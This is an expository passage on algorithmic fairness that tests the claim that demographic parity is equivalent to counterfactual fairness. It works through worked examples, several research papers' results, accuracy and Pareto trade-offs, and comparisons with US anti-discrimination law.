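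Their explanation defines sex, *A*, by physical features visible in the image. Beards do not cause short hair, so hair length is not a descendant of *A* in their graph. If *A* instead meant being raised as a boy or a girl, it would affect hair length, and a classifier that relied on hair length would also violate counterfactual fairness.

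## Why demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness

If the sensitive attribute *A* is exogenous, every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. The converse holds only in a much weaker sense, although Rosenblatt and Witter argue for it and conclude that the two criteria are "basically equivalent". If they were equivalent, designers could ensure counterfactual fairness by equalising the distributions of predictions across groups, without a causal model.

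### A causal model built to fit the predictor

According to Theorem 4 in their paper, one can turn any predictor that satisfies parity into a method for estimating latent variables (their term for unobserved variables such as *U*) and a counterfactually fair predictor that uses them. The proof has three steps.

1. Take a predictor *Ŷ*′(*x*, *a*) that satisfies parity.
2. Call its output the latent variable, *u* = *Ŷ*′(*x*, *a*). Parity makes *u* independent of *A*, which Rosenblatt and Witter require of every latent variable.
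3. Predict *Ŷ* = *u*. This formula does not contain *A*, so changing *A* while holding *u* fixed leaves the prediction unchanged.

The new predictor gives everyone the same prediction as the old one and adds only a causal interpretation, which can be absurd. Suppose scores *X* follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in each group, with mean 0 in group 0 and mean 1 in group 1. A school predicts *X* for people in group 0 and 1 − *X* for people in group 1, which reverses the ranking within group 1. Its predictions are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, so they satisfy demographic parity and the theorem applies. The structural equation that makes this predictor counterfactually fair is *X* = *U* in group 0 and *X* = 1 − *U* in group 1. This equation implies that the best students in one group would have been the worst in the other.

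One can always complete the model by drawing *A* and *u* independently, then drawing the features from their actual distribution among people with that group and that prediction. This reproduces the joint distribution of groups and features exactly, so every deterministic predictor that satisfies parity is counterfactually fair in some causal model that agrees with all the data. But the theorem does not show whether a real applicant would have received the same prediction in the other group, because that depends on how applicants actually get their scores.

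In their review of related work, Rosenblatt and Witter accept that parity does not imply counterfactual fairness once someone has specified a causal model. They consider a different setting, in which they have only the predictor and "can build a causal model of our choice". They call the model in their proof trivial, and they write in the published abstract that algorithms satisfying parity "can be trivially modified" to be counterfactually fair. But they present the two criteria as basically the same in the title, abstract and conclusion.

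Silva considers the theorem incorrect and calls the mistake reification, which means treating a mathematical construct as a real cause. Kusner and colleagues advised modellers to base latent variables on explicit domain knowledge, but here the only reason to believe in *u* is that someone's predictor produced it. The disagreement is partly about what the theorem claims. The theorem is true if it claims only that a suitable model exists. Silva objects to the stronger reading that parity makes a predictor fair in a world the designer did not choose.

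### The same scores with different counterfactuals

To refute the stronger reading, Silva gives a counterexample in which *A* is exogenous. Let *X*<sub>0</sub> be the score a person would have in group 0, and *X*<sub>1</sub> the score the same person would have in group 1. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. Suppose both are normal with variance 1, their means are 0 and 1, and their correlation is *ρ*. The predictor subtracts the average of the person's group, so *Ŷ* = *X* − *A*. (Silva's printed special case gives both scores a mean of 1 but omits the means from the resulting formula. The values used here avoid that slip.)

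Parity holds exactly, because *Ŷ* is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 in each group.

Now take a person in group 0 with a score of 1.5, who receives a prediction of 1.5. Their prediction in group 1 depends on what *X*<sub>1</sub> would be for someone with *X*<sub>0</sub> = 1.5. By the usual formula for correlated normal variables, *X*<sub>1</sub> then has mean 1 + 1.5*ρ* and variance 1 − *ρ*². Subtracting the group 1 average of 1 gives a counterfactual prediction with

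mean 1.5*ρ* and variance 1 − *ρ*².

Counterfactual fairness requires this prediction to be 1.5 with certainty, which happens only if *ρ* = 1. To see what other values of *ρ* would mean for this person, suppose the school admits everyone with a prediction above 1. It then admits 15.9% of each group, including this person.

| Correlation *ρ* | Average prediction in group 1 | Standard deviation | Chance of admission in group 1 |
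| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 1.35 | 0.44 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 39% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 16% |
| −1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0% |

If *ρ* = 0.5, people who do well in one group tend to do well in the other, but this person would probably have been rejected. If *ρ* = 0, a person's score in one group is independent of their score in the other, so this person would have had the same chance of acceptance as anyone else. If *ρ* = −1, this person would have been as far below average in group 1 as they are above average in group 0.

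Across the whole population, the difference between a person's two predictions has mean 0 and variance 2 − 2*ρ*. With *ρ* = 0.5, the root mean square difference is 1, as large as the standard deviation of the predictions. For every *ρ*, the predictions would have the same distribution if everyone were in group 0 as if everyone were in group 1. The predictor therefore satisfies interventional parity as well as demographic parity, but it can still give almost every person a different prediction if their group changes.

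Silva makes the general point by imagining an adversary who, given any predictor that satisfies parity, picks a causal model that fits the data but makes the predictor unfair. In the example, choosing *ρ* = 0 is enough. The adversary cannot do this if the predictor gives everyone the same output.

### Why no data reveal the correlation

The records contain *X*<sub>0</sub> for people in group 0 and *X*<sub>1</sub> for people in group 1, but never both for the same person. They determine the mean and variance of each variable, but not the correlation between the two, which could be anything from −1 to 1 no matter how many records there are.

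A randomised experiment would not help either, even if an experimenter could assign people to groups, because each participant would have a score in only one group. Similarly, the drug trial could not show how Alice would have done on another dose.

Other variables can narrow the range of possible values of *ρ* if *A* does not affect them. Suppose the school knows each student's level of knowledge on arrival, and that this level does not depend on group membership and explains 80% of the variance of scores in each group, in the same direction. This part of the score is common to *X*<sub>0</sub> and *X*<sub>1</sub>. The remaining 20% could be anywhere from perfectly opposed to perfectly correlated between the two scores, so *ρ* lies between 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. With *ρ* = 0.6, the typical change in *Ŷ* is still √0.8, or about 0.89, even though knowledge on arrival explains most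 of the variance.

Many causal models avoid this problem with an assumption that is easy to overlook. For example, the equation *X* = *A* + *U* uses the same *U* for a person in either group, so *X*<sub>0</sub> = *U* and *X*<sub>1</sub> = 1 + *U*. Everyone would score exactly one point more in group 1 than in group 0, so the correlation *ρ* between *X*<sub>0</sub> and *X*<sub>1</sub> is 1, even though *ρ* does not appear in the equation.

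Silva contrasts this equation with *X* = *A* + *U*<sub>A</sub>, in which each person has one background term for group 0 and another for group 1. If the two terms have the same distribution, no experiment can distinguish the equations, yet *X* − *A* is always counterfactually fair under the first equation and generally not under the second. Silva warns that even an expert in causal models may get confused about what the first equation claims.

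A single *U* may not capture everything else that affects the score, because other influences can work differently in each group. Suppose some members of group 0 get tutoring at a club that admits only their group, while some members of group 1 get it through a scholarship reserved for theirs. Someone who would get tutoring through the club as a member of group 0 might not win the scholarship as a member of group 1, so *ρ* is below 1.

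The same issue arises for methods that match ranks. We can always write a continuous score as *X* = *F*<sub>a</sub><sup>−1</sup>(*U*), where *U* is the person's rank within their own group. As Silva points out, this does not make *U* a background variable in the causal sense. The formula gives correct counterfactuals only if each person would keep the same rank in the other group.

### Assumptions under which parity is enough

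Silva's version of the correct result is that strong causal assumptions imply that parity implies counterfactual fairness. For a single continuous score, three assumptions are sufficient:

- *A* is exogenous.
- Each person would have the same rank in either group.
- Within each group, a higher score always leads to a higher prediction.

To see why, take a person at the 80th percentile of scores in their group. The third assumption implies that they are also at the 80th percentile of predictions, and the first two imply that they would have been at the 80th percentile in the other group as well. Parity makes the 80th percentile of predictions the same in both groups, so the person would have received the same prediction in the other group. The same argument works at every percentile.

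Silva's counterexample shows what can happen without the second assumption. The school that ranks group 1 in reverse order violates the third. Even if *ρ* = 1, a person with *U* = 1.5 would receive a prediction of 1.5 from that school in group 0 and −1.5 in group 1.

These assumptions are not enough when there are several features. Suppose a school infers two independent abilities, *U*<sub>1</sub> and *U*<sub>2</sub>, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups. It predicts 2*U*<sub>1</sub> + *U*<sub>2</sub> for group 0 and *U*<sub>1</sub> + 2*U*<sub>2</sub> for group 1. Both formulas increase with each ability, and parity holds because the predictions are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 5 in both groups. But a person with *U*<sub>1</sub> = 1 and *U*<sub>2</sub> = 0 would get a prediction of 2 in group 0 and 1 in group 1.

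Demographic parity does guarantee counterfactual fairness when both groups share a single linear formula, as in Silva's discussion of the additive case. If every structural equation is additive, changing a person's group shifts their prediction by the same amount, whoever they are. Parity requires this amount to be zero, which makes the predictor counterfactually fair. Silva considers this result far less interesting than a general equivalence because it depends mostly on the equations being additive.

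### Models in which only a lottery is fair

When the causal model is fixed, counterfactual fairness can be far more demanding than parity. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, study a college that sees only each applicant's race and test score. Let *d*(*x*) be the probability that it admits someone with record *x*. Counterfactual fairness requires

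*d*(*x*) = Σ<sub>x′</sub> *d*(*x*′) · P(*x*′ | *x*),

where P(*x*′ | *x*) is the probability that someone with record *x* would have had record *x*′ in the other group. In words, a person's chance of admission must equal the average chance over the records they might have had.

Suppose that any score in one group could have been any score in the other. The fair policies then follow from a short argument.

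1. Find the record with the highest chance of admission, and suppose it belongs to someone in group 0.
2. This chance must equal the average over all records in group 1. No record there has a higher chance, so every one of them must have this same maximum chance.
3. Everyone in group 0 would have had one of those records in group 1, so they must all have the maximum chance too.

To be counterfactually fair in this model, the college must admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their score. Admitting the top fifth of each group satisfies demographic parity but violates counterfactual fairness.

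More generally, Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, under similar conditions, a fair policy must treat people alike if they match on every variable that *A* does not affect. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could use age to decide whom to admit but still could not use test scores.

The same conclusion applies to Silva's example whenever *ρ* is strictly between −1 and 1. If the school has only the score and the group, the only exactly fair decisions are lotteries, even with *ρ* = 0.99. A function of the true background variables could be fair and informative, but the school can't recover those variables from one score. But at *ρ* = 1, the school can use *X* − *A*.

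Nilforoshan and colleagues discuss this exception, in which changing an applicant's race shifts their score by a constant *c*, so pass marks that differ by *c* are fair. They consider such constant shifts unusual because they expect real effects to vary between people in complicated ways. If they are right, the additive models that make counterfactual fairness easy to achieve are usually wrong.

The lottery result depends on requiring exact equality. With *ρ* = 0.99, the typical change in *X* − *A* is only about 0.14 standard deviations. Many schools might accept a difference that small, and admitting people at random to remove it would not be worthwhile.

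### Approximate fairness across several models

Russell, Kusner and colleagues, in *When Worlds Collide* (2017), proposed a way to allow for small differences. The researchers are the same four who introduced counterfactual fairness. They call a predictor *f* (*ε*, *δ*)-approximately counterfactually fair if, for every record *x*, *a* and every other group *a*′,

P(|*f*(*X*<sub>A←a</sub>, *a*) − *f*(*X*<sub>A←a′</sub>, *a*′)| ≤ *ε* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) ≥ 1 − *δ*.

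Under this condition, a person's prediction may change by more than *ε* with probability at most *δ*. For the person with a score of 1.5 in Silva's example, the chance that *X* − *A* changes by at most 0.5 is 100% if *ρ* = 1, about 72% if *ρ* = 0.9, and about 31% if *ρ* = 0.5. If *ε* = *δ* = 0, the two predictions must be equal, which is the stricter version of counterfactual fairness.

Approximate fairness is also useful when experts disagree about the causal model. Russell and colleagues argue that requiring exact fairness in several models at once tends to rule out every useful predictor. In Silva's example, a predictor that is fair with *ρ* = 1 may use only a person's difference from their group's average. If it must also be fair with *ρ* = −1, it must give the same prediction to people equally far above and below that average. The school could then distinguish typical applicants from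 unusual ones, but not good ones from bad ones. If a third model with *ρ* = 0.5 is added, the school can only use a lottery.

Their method, multi-world fairness, works as follows:

1. Fit each candidate causal model to the data.
2. For each person, use each model to generate the records they might have had in the other group.
3. Train a predictor to minimise its average error plus *λ* times a penalty. The penalty adds up, over all the models, the average amount by which predictions change beyond *ε*.
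4. Try different values of *λ* and keep the smallest one that satisfies the fairness condition.

Only training requires the counterfactual records. A school can apply the trained predictor to new students without inferring their background variables.

Russell and colleagues considered averaging the fair predictors from the different models instead, but rejected this because the average could be very unfair to a particular person in one model, or in all of them. A regulator might also want a limit on unfairness in the worst case.

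"When Worlds Collide: Integrating Different Counterfactual Assumptions in Fairness" tested multi-world fairness on Black and white students in the law school data, using Kusner and colleagues' level 2 and level 3 models. Each predictor was trained on 80% of the data, and the results were averaged over five runs. As *ε*, the allowed difference between counterfactual predictions, was reduced, the error rose from that of an unconstrained predictor towards that of a constant one. A second test predicted reoffending with two models that differed in which variables influence the COMPAS risk score. Even under strict limits, the method was much more accurate than a constant predictor. Both tests required the fairness condition to hold for 95% of people, so the remaining 5% had no guarantee.

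A reviewer for the NIPS conference, where the paper appeared, objected that the method still requires a finite list of candidate models and provides no way to get one. This limitation is serious because fairness with *ρ* = 1 and *ρ* = 0.9 does not protect anyone if the true value is 0.3.

Zennaro and Ivanovska (2018), in *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models*, combine experts' causal graphs by voting on each arrow. An earlier theorem shows that no voting rule has every desirable property, including keeping the combined graph free of loops. They avoid this limitation by considering the arrows in order, starting with those closest to the predictor. They also remove the sensitive attribute *A* and all its descendants, which ensures fairness in the combined graph. However, an expert who was outvoted on an arrow from *A* to some feature may still consider the result unfair.

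### Bounds on the counterfactual effect

One can calculate the largest and smallest effects that the data allow instead of choosing a list of models. *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2019) assumes a known causal graph with independent background variables. It proves that the data fail to determine a counterfactual prediction if and only if the person's known record includes a variable that *A* affects and that in turn affects the prediction. A test score is a typical example. The person's actual score is evidence about their background, but the data do not show how that background would have affected their score in the other group.

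Their bounds replace the unknown counterfactual features with the most and least favourable values. Suppose a lender approves 78% of people in group 0 who passed a test. In group 1, it approves 80% of those who passed and 30% of those who failed. If someone in group 0 who passed had instead belonged to group 1, they might have passed or failed, so their chance of approval would have been between 30% and 80%. The effect of changing their group is therefore between −48 and +2 percentage points.

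We can often narrow the bounds by using the pass rates. Suppose 90% of each group passes and *A* is exogenous. Only 10% of people would fail in group 1, so at most one in nine of those who pass in group 0 would fail in group 1. Their chance of approval in group 1 is then at least 8/9 · 80% + 1/9 · 30% ≈ 74%, and the effect is between about −4 and +2 percentage points.

Wu and colleagues call a predictor *τ*-counterfactually fair if the effect is at most *τ* in either direction. With *τ* = 5 points, the narrower interval proves that the lender treats these people fairly, while the wider one is inconclusive. An interval that lies entirely outside the range from −*τ* to *τ* proves unfairness.

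They tested their bounds on 100,000 simulated records whose true causal model they knew. The table shows the effect of changing a person's group, for each of four combinations of features.

| Features | Lower bound | True effect | Upper bound | Verdict with *τ* = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combination 1 | 0.105 | 0.328 | 0.399 | Unfair |
| Combination 2 | 0.177 | 0.467 | 0.471 | Unfair |
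| Combination 3 | −0.082 | −0.038 | 0.147 | Undecided |
| Combination 4 | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.374 | Unfair |

All four intervals contain the true effect. The bounds correctly identify the three unfair cases but can't confirm that the third case is fair.

Wu and colleagues also used the bounds to adjust existing classifiers until the worst possible effect was within 5 points. On the simulated data, the adjusted logistic regression was 62.5% accurate, compared with 56.6% for one that used only non-descendants of *A*. A third classifier, based on Kusner and colleagues' level 3 method, was 59.7% accurate. It assumed additive error terms, but the simulated world was not additive, so subtracting group averages did not remove the effect of *A*. For one combination of features, changing a person's group would certainly have changed this classifier's decision.

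Later work relaxes some assumptions. *PC-Fairness* (2019) extends the bounds to path-specific fairness. Rho and colleagues allow unobserved common causes, and the bounds from their sampling method approach the tightest possible as the data grow. Their results for COMPAS show how much uncertainty can remain. For women charged with a misdemeanour who had at most two prior offences, being male would have raised the chance of a high score by between 8 and 47 percentage points. For women charged with a felony who had more than two prior offences, it would have lowered the chance by between 2 and 41 points. These are 95% intervals, so they exclude the most extreme sampled models.

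For race, Rho and colleagues found a counterfactual effect of exactly zero, although the share of defendants with high scores was 25 percentage points larger among African-Americans than among other defendants. The effect is zero because the causal graph they inferred has no path of arrows from race to the score. Narrow bounds on an effect can therefore come from a strong assumption as well as from informative data. Someone who believes that race affects a person's recorded offences, for example through policing, would add an arrow and get a different result.

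*Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs* (Su, Tan and colleagues, 2026) addresses uncertainty about the causal graph. Algorithms that infer graphs from data often find that two variables are connected but can't tell which way the arrow points. Checking every possible graph quickly becomes impractical. Su and colleagues instead sort the variables into definite descendants of *A*, definite non-descendants and possible descendants, using statistical tests that involve only *A* and its immediate neighbours in the graph. If a person's record includes three possible descendants, there are at most 2³ = 8 cases to consider, however many graphs there are. They calculate bounds over these cases and penalise the worst violation when adjusting the predictor. However, their graphs cannot represent unobserved common causes, so the bounds can be wrong if such causes exist.

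### What survives of the equivalence claim

Demographic parity and counterfactual fairness do not require the same thing. In Silva's example, a predictor with perfect parity may treat each person the same whichever group they are in, or it may reverse everyone's position when their group changes, and the records would be the same in either case. Parity has even less connection to path-specific fairness, which permits some effects of *A* and can therefore allow large gaps between groups.

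Rosenblatt and Witter's construction does support a narrower claim about what an auditor can prove. Suppose the auditor knows that *A* is exogenous but knows nothing else about what causes the features. A violation of parity proves that the predictor is counterfactually unfair. If parity holds, the predictor is fair under some causal model that fits the data, so the auditor can't prove that it is unfair. The auditor can't prove that it is fair either, unless the predictor ignores the features altogether.

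If we also know that group membership does not affect age, we can apply a stricter test. *A* is then still exogenous among people of the same age, so a counterfactually fair predictor must satisfy parity at every age. A lender that approved mostly young people from one group and mostly old people from the other could satisfy parity overall but would fail this test.

The equivalence claim is also a fair criticism of some common methods. A modeller who fits an additive equation to a single score and predicts from the residual is subtracting group averages, as a simple parity method would. Calling the result counterfactually fair assumes that everyone would keep the same position in the other group. Silva notes that Kusner and colleagues used such equations as illustrations and did not claim that they hold universally. Designers who rely on them need a reason to believe that *ρ* is close to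 1 in their case, and a good fit to the data does not show this.

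## Choosing between the criteria: accuracy, ranking, outcomes and law

Both criteria usually make predictions less accurate, and they can favour different people. Rosenblatt and Witter measured both effects on the law school data in an experiment published in 2023. They divided students into four groups by race and sex and predicted first-year grades using six methods, all based on linear regression. The table gives each method's root mean squared error and the result of a Kruskal–Wallis test, which they used to check demographic parity.

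| Method | Basis of the prediction | Error | Kruskal–Wallis *p* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full regression | LSAT, college grades, race, sex | 0.881 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ |
| "Level 1" | LSAT and college grades | 0.933 | 1 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| Level 2 | Inferred knowledge | 0.936 | 0.951 |
| Level 3 | Error terms of LSAT and college grades | 0.908 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Normal formula | Full regression, standardised within each group | 0.919 | 0.983 |
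| Quantile mapping | Full regression, matched by rank | 0.921 | 0.998 |

Rosenblatt and Witter report in their abstract that the two simple conversions in the last rows beat all three counterfactual methods on fairness, accuracy and efficiency. On these data, however, Level 3 was more accurate than either conversion. The conversions had lower error than Level 2, the only counterfactual method to pass the test, but by less than 2%. They also report that experiments on loan defaults and simulated health care data supported their findings.

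### What the test can detect

The Kruskal–Wallis test ranks all the predictions from lowest to highest, ignoring group, and compares the groups' average ranks. Its statistic, *H*, is the share of the variance in ranks that lies between the groups, multiplied by *N* − 1, where *N* is the number of people. The *p*-value is the probability of an *H* at least this large if every group had the same distribution of predictions.

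The test mainly detects whether one group's predictions are generally higher than another's, and it can miss differences in spread. In the earlier example, one group has scores of 45, 50, 60 and 65, and the other has scores of 30, 50, 60 and 80. The average rank is 4.5 in both groups, so *H* is zero even though the distributions differ. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that groups can have the same median but different distributions.

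A high *p*-value is therefore weak evidence of parity. The two conversions are designed to equalise the groups, but Level 2 does not guarantee that they will be equal. Its estimates of knowledge can have the same average in every group but different spreads, and this test would probably not detect that difference.

A tiny *p*-value does not imply a large gap either. Level 3 had an *H* of 69.3. With 4,000 students, group membership would account for less than 2% of the variance in ranks.

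### Does the experiment count against counterfactual fairness?

Silva argues that it doesn't, partly because two of the methods represent the criterion poorly. Level 1 in Kusner and colleagues' paper uses only variables that *A* does not affect. Rosenblatt and Witter thought such variables almost never exist in practice, so they deleted race and sex and kept both scores. This is fairness through unawareness, which counterfactual fairness was meant to improve on.

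Level 3 used the intended kind of input, but its causal model seems to be wrong. The model assumes that the error terms are independent of race and sex, but Rosenblatt and Witter found that the LSAT error terms clearly differed between the four groups (*p* ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁸). A regression with one weight for race and one for sex forces the errors to average zero for each race and each sex, but not for each combination, such as Black women. It also doesn't force the errors to have the same distribution in each group. Silva points out that a predictor built on a misspecified model can't refute the definition. The parity violation is still useful to a designer as a sign that the model is wrong.

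### The smallest possible loss of accuracy

A single experiment cannot show whether a better algorithm would have lost less accuracy. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, calculated the minimum loss under counterfactual fairness. They assume that *A* is exogenous and that a person's record and group together determine *U*. The most accurate fair predictor then works as follows:

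1. Make the most accurate prediction for the person's actual record.
2. Do the same for the record the person would have had in the other group.
3. Average the two predictions, weighting each by the size of the group it assumes.

In the earlier arrests example, the most accurate prediction for a person with *U* = 1 is 6 in group 1 and 4 in group 0. The groups are equally large, so the fair prediction is the average, 5. This averaging method recomputes *X* when it changes *A*, unlike Anthis and Veitch's.

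The minimum increase in mean squared error is

Var(*A*) · E[(*m*<sub>1</sub>(*U*) − *m*<sub>0</sub>(*U*))²]

where *m*<sub>a</sub>(*U*) is the average outcome in group *a* for people with background *U*. With equal groups, Var(*A*) is ¼. In the car insurance example, *A* has no effect on accident costs, so fairness costs nothing. Among the graduates, *A* adds 1 to the outcome, so the increase is ¼ · 1² = 0.25. For arrests, *A* adds 2 and the increase is ¼ · 2² = 1.

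If *A* is exogenous, every counterfactually fair predictor also satisfies demographic parity, so requiring parity never reduces accuracy more than requiring counterfactual fairness. The two requirements reduce accuracy equally in these three examples because *A* shifts everyone's outcome by the same amount, but the reductions can also be very different. In Silva's example, scores have variance 1 in each group, with mean 0 in group 0 and mean 1 in group 1. Suppose a student's grade equals the score plus unpredictable noise. Adding 0.5 to every prediction in group 0 and subtracting 0.5 in group 1 achieves parity and raises the mean squared error by 0.25. But if the correlation *ρ* between the scores a person would have in the two groups is strictly between −1 and 1, the most accurate counterfactually fair predictor gives everyone a prediction of 0.5, which raises the error by 1.25.

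Zhou and colleagues tested their approach on simulated students, because real data do not contain anyone's true counterfactual record. They trained a generative model on the law school data, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and did not give the methods they tested the counterfactuals. A version of their method that also trains on estimated counterfactual records had lower error than a predictor that used only the background variables, and its predictions changed less when sex changed. An unconstrained predictor was more accurate than both but the least fair.

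Designers who consider some effects of *A* acceptable can measure how much accuracy they lose by removing each of the others. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, did this for salary predictions based on 2018 US census data, with gender as the attribute. Removing gender's indirect effect, through variables such as education, work and family status, raised the error most. Removing its direct effect reduced the pay gap most relative to the accuracy lost. They conclude that fairness and accuracy almost always conflict, where accuracy is measured on the recorded outcomes. Anthis and Veitch showed that the conflict can disappear when the goal is accuracy in an unbiased population.

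### Keeping the order within each group

Rosenblatt and Witter also compared how the methods ranked individuals. They picked 40 Black men at random from the law school data and ordered them by predicted grade. The full regression and the two conversions gave the same order, since the conversions preserve ranks within a group. Levels 1, 2 and 3 gave orders that were very different from the regression's and from one another.

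They suggest that a fair algorithm should preserve the order of people within each group, so that someone who ranks above another member under an unfair predictor also does so under the fair one. They reason that a person who does better than another under the same unfair conditions should still do better once those conditions are gone. They also believe that stable rankings make fair algorithms easier to trust.

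However, members of the same group may not face the same conditions. Suppose discrimination lowers one woman's score from 80 to 60 and another's from 75 to 70. Preserving the order of their actual scores ranks the second woman first, even though the first would have scored higher without discrimination. The proposal works best when unfair treatment affects everyone in a group about equally, which is also when simple additive causal models work best.

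Rosenblatt and Witter prove that their requirement can conflict with counterfactual fairness. In their example, exactly one of two people, Teal and Lucas, is charming, and each is equally likely to be the one. A predictor forecasts success only for the charming person if both are short, and only for the other person if both are tall. Each has a 50% chance of a good forecast at either height, so the predictor is counterfactually fair, but changing both people's height reverses which of them is ranked higher. The predictor passes because the definition compares only distributions, and it would fail the stricter version that requires equal predictions. Silva objects that the example also depends on a link between two people's characteristics, which counterfactual fairness does not consider.

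Silva finds the unstable rankings unsurprising. Each method uses different information, and grades in these data are hard to predict, so even good methods should disagree. Silva took samples of 40 Black students and compared their order under the full regression with the order of their actual grades. The two orders were only weakly correlated, so a method that preserves the regression's order also preserves many of its mistakes.

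The noise means that a school should be cautious about small differences in predicted grades, whichever method it uses, but it isn't evidence that the counterfactual methods rank students better. Preserving the original ranking makes more sense when it is accurate and the remaining unfairness is mainly between groups.

### Policies that are worse on every goal

A school cares about more than accurate predictions. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider a college that wants its students to graduate and also values diversity. They call a policy strongly Pareto dominated if there is one alternative that every decision-maker they consider would prefer. They prove that policies satisfying any of several causal criteria, including counterfactual fairness, are almost always strongly Pareto dominated.

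For example, suppose a college has 100 places and 200 applicants, half from a majority group and half from a minority. In each group, 50 applicants have strong records and 50 have weak ones. Majority applicants have a 90% chance of graduating if their records are strong and 50% if they are weak. For minority applicants, the chances are 80% and 40%. If any applicant might have had either a strong or a weak record if they had belonged to the other group, only a lottery is counterfactually fair.

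| Policy | Minority students | Expected graduates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lottery | 50 | 65 |
| All strong applicants | 50 | 85 |
| 45 strong majority applicants, all 50 strong and 5 weak minority applicants | 55 | 82.5 |

The last policy produces more graduates and admits more minority students than the lottery, so anyone who cares about both goals would prefer it, however they weigh them.

In general, an efficient policy sets a pass mark for each group and admits everyone above it. Counterfactual fairness requires that nobody who passes in their own group could have failed in the other. If changing a person's group can raise or lower their score unpredictably, the policy will usually violate this requirement for people near the mark.

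Nilforoshan and colleagues also simulated 100,000 applicants whose race affected their educational opportunities, which in turn affected their preparation and test scores. They found the best policy under each of five causal criteria. Counterfactual fairness again allowed only a lottery. For each of the five policies, they could find another that improved both graduation and diversity.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

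- Decision-makers agree on who is worth admitting and on the order of applicants within each group. They differ only in how much they value diversity.
- The college may use race and set a different pass mark for each group.
- The value of admitting an applicant varies continuously, so large numbers of applicants are not tied.
- The causal effects are not one of the rare exceptions. One is the case where changing race shifts every score by the same constant.
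- The college must satisfy the criterion exactly.

The last two assumptions limit this theorem in the same way as they limit the lottery result.

One can also reject the theorem's standard for judging policies. Someone who thinks it wrong for race to affect a person's chances might accept fewer students graduating to prevent it, but the theorem does not allow for that preference. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) makes a related criticism, that the goals a policy maximises can themselves be unfair. It also gives cases in which every policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness seems unfair.

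Silva does not name Nilforoshan and colleagues but writes that anyone who expects counterfactual fairness alone to guarantee Pareto optimality has misunderstood it. In Silva's view, the criterion determines what information a prediction may use, and an institution can add other goals, such as a minimum intake from some background, when it makes decisions. This is a reasonable account of the criterion's purpose. But if the fair prediction ranks members of a group differently from their chances of graduating, the college will still get fewer graduates than it could, wherever it sets the pass marks.

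Others accept the theorem and judge policies by their results. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), whose later version restates the theorem, recommends designing algorithms around their consequences in each setting. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) proposes a measure based on how decisions affect people's lives. Many efficient policies can satisfy this measure.

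Demographic parity does better here. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) reports that earlier work proved that the best policy under parity applies a separate pass mark to each group's most accurate predictions. Efficient policies take the same form. If maximising graduation alone would admit a smaller share of the minority than of the majority, parity is one of the efficient compromises. In the example, admitting all the strong applicants satisfies parity, and no policy produces more graduates.

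### When the disadvantage continues

Discrimination often continues after a college admits someone or a bank makes a loan. Silva gives the example of a business owner whose community is prejudiced against the owner's ethnic group. Suppose equally capable owners default 10% of the time in group 0 and 20% in group 1, only because some customers avoid businesses owned by group 1. If the groups are the same size, the best counterfactually fair prediction is 15% for everyone.

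This prediction is too low for group 1 and too high for the other group. A bank that rejects anyone with a predicted risk above 16% would now lend to group 1, but one in five of these borrowers would default. If 80% of its borrowers came from group 1, the overall default rate would be 18%, so a bank that set aside enough money for a 15% default rate would fall short. The outcome here is real, unlike in biased police records, and correcting the prediction does not change how many borrowers default.

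Silva accepts that the loan may not help the applicant, but disagrees that the bank should therefore refuse it. As in the disability example, Silva wants institutions to carry more of the risk. Governments or charities could cover part of the loss, or tax incentives could encourage banks to take the risk. Without such support, a fair prediction may only shift the harm from people refused loans to borrowers who can't repay.

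The bank can also use both predictions. Silva suggests screening out extreme cases with the ordinary risk prediction, then ranking the remaining applicants by the fair one. The bank could use the ordinary prediction to set its reserves too. Another option is to accept disadvantaged applicants who fall just below the usual threshold, but Silva notes that the size of this allowance would be hard to choose and likely to cause disputes.

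Silva separates predictions from decisions. A school can predict each applicant's grades independently, but with limited places, admitting one applicant may mean rejecting another. Silva recommends predicting performance and then allocating places by a fixed rule. An algorithm trained to imitate past admissions decisions would copy the biases in those decisions, and the records do not show how rejected applicants would have done.

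### Comparison with US law

Neither criterion is a legal test. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, distinguishes disparate treatment, where an employer treats someone differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, where a neutral practice disadvantages a group.

Disparate impact resembles demographic parity because both start from differences between groups. Under the four-fifths rule in the 1978 federal guidelines, agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, below the limit. Hiring 42% of the women would raise that to 84%, which meets the rule but still violates exact parity.

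A gap in hiring rates is also only the first step in a disparate impact case. Under the traditional procedure, as Knappenberger (2026) describes it in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, the employer can respond that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. The plaintiff must then show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Demographic parity requires equal hiring rates even when the practice serves such a purpose.

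Disparate treatment is closer to counterfactual fairness, and Nilforoshan and colleagues describe such criteria as formal versions of disparate treatment. Courts often ask whether the characteristic was a but-for cause, meaning the decision would have been different without it. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described this test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes.

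A court usually considers the decision about an applicant with a given record, whereas counterfactual fairness also accounts for how that record would have differed if the applicant had belonged to another group. A counterfactually fair prediction can therefore change when only the group label is switched, as in the insurance example, so it may look like disparate treatment.

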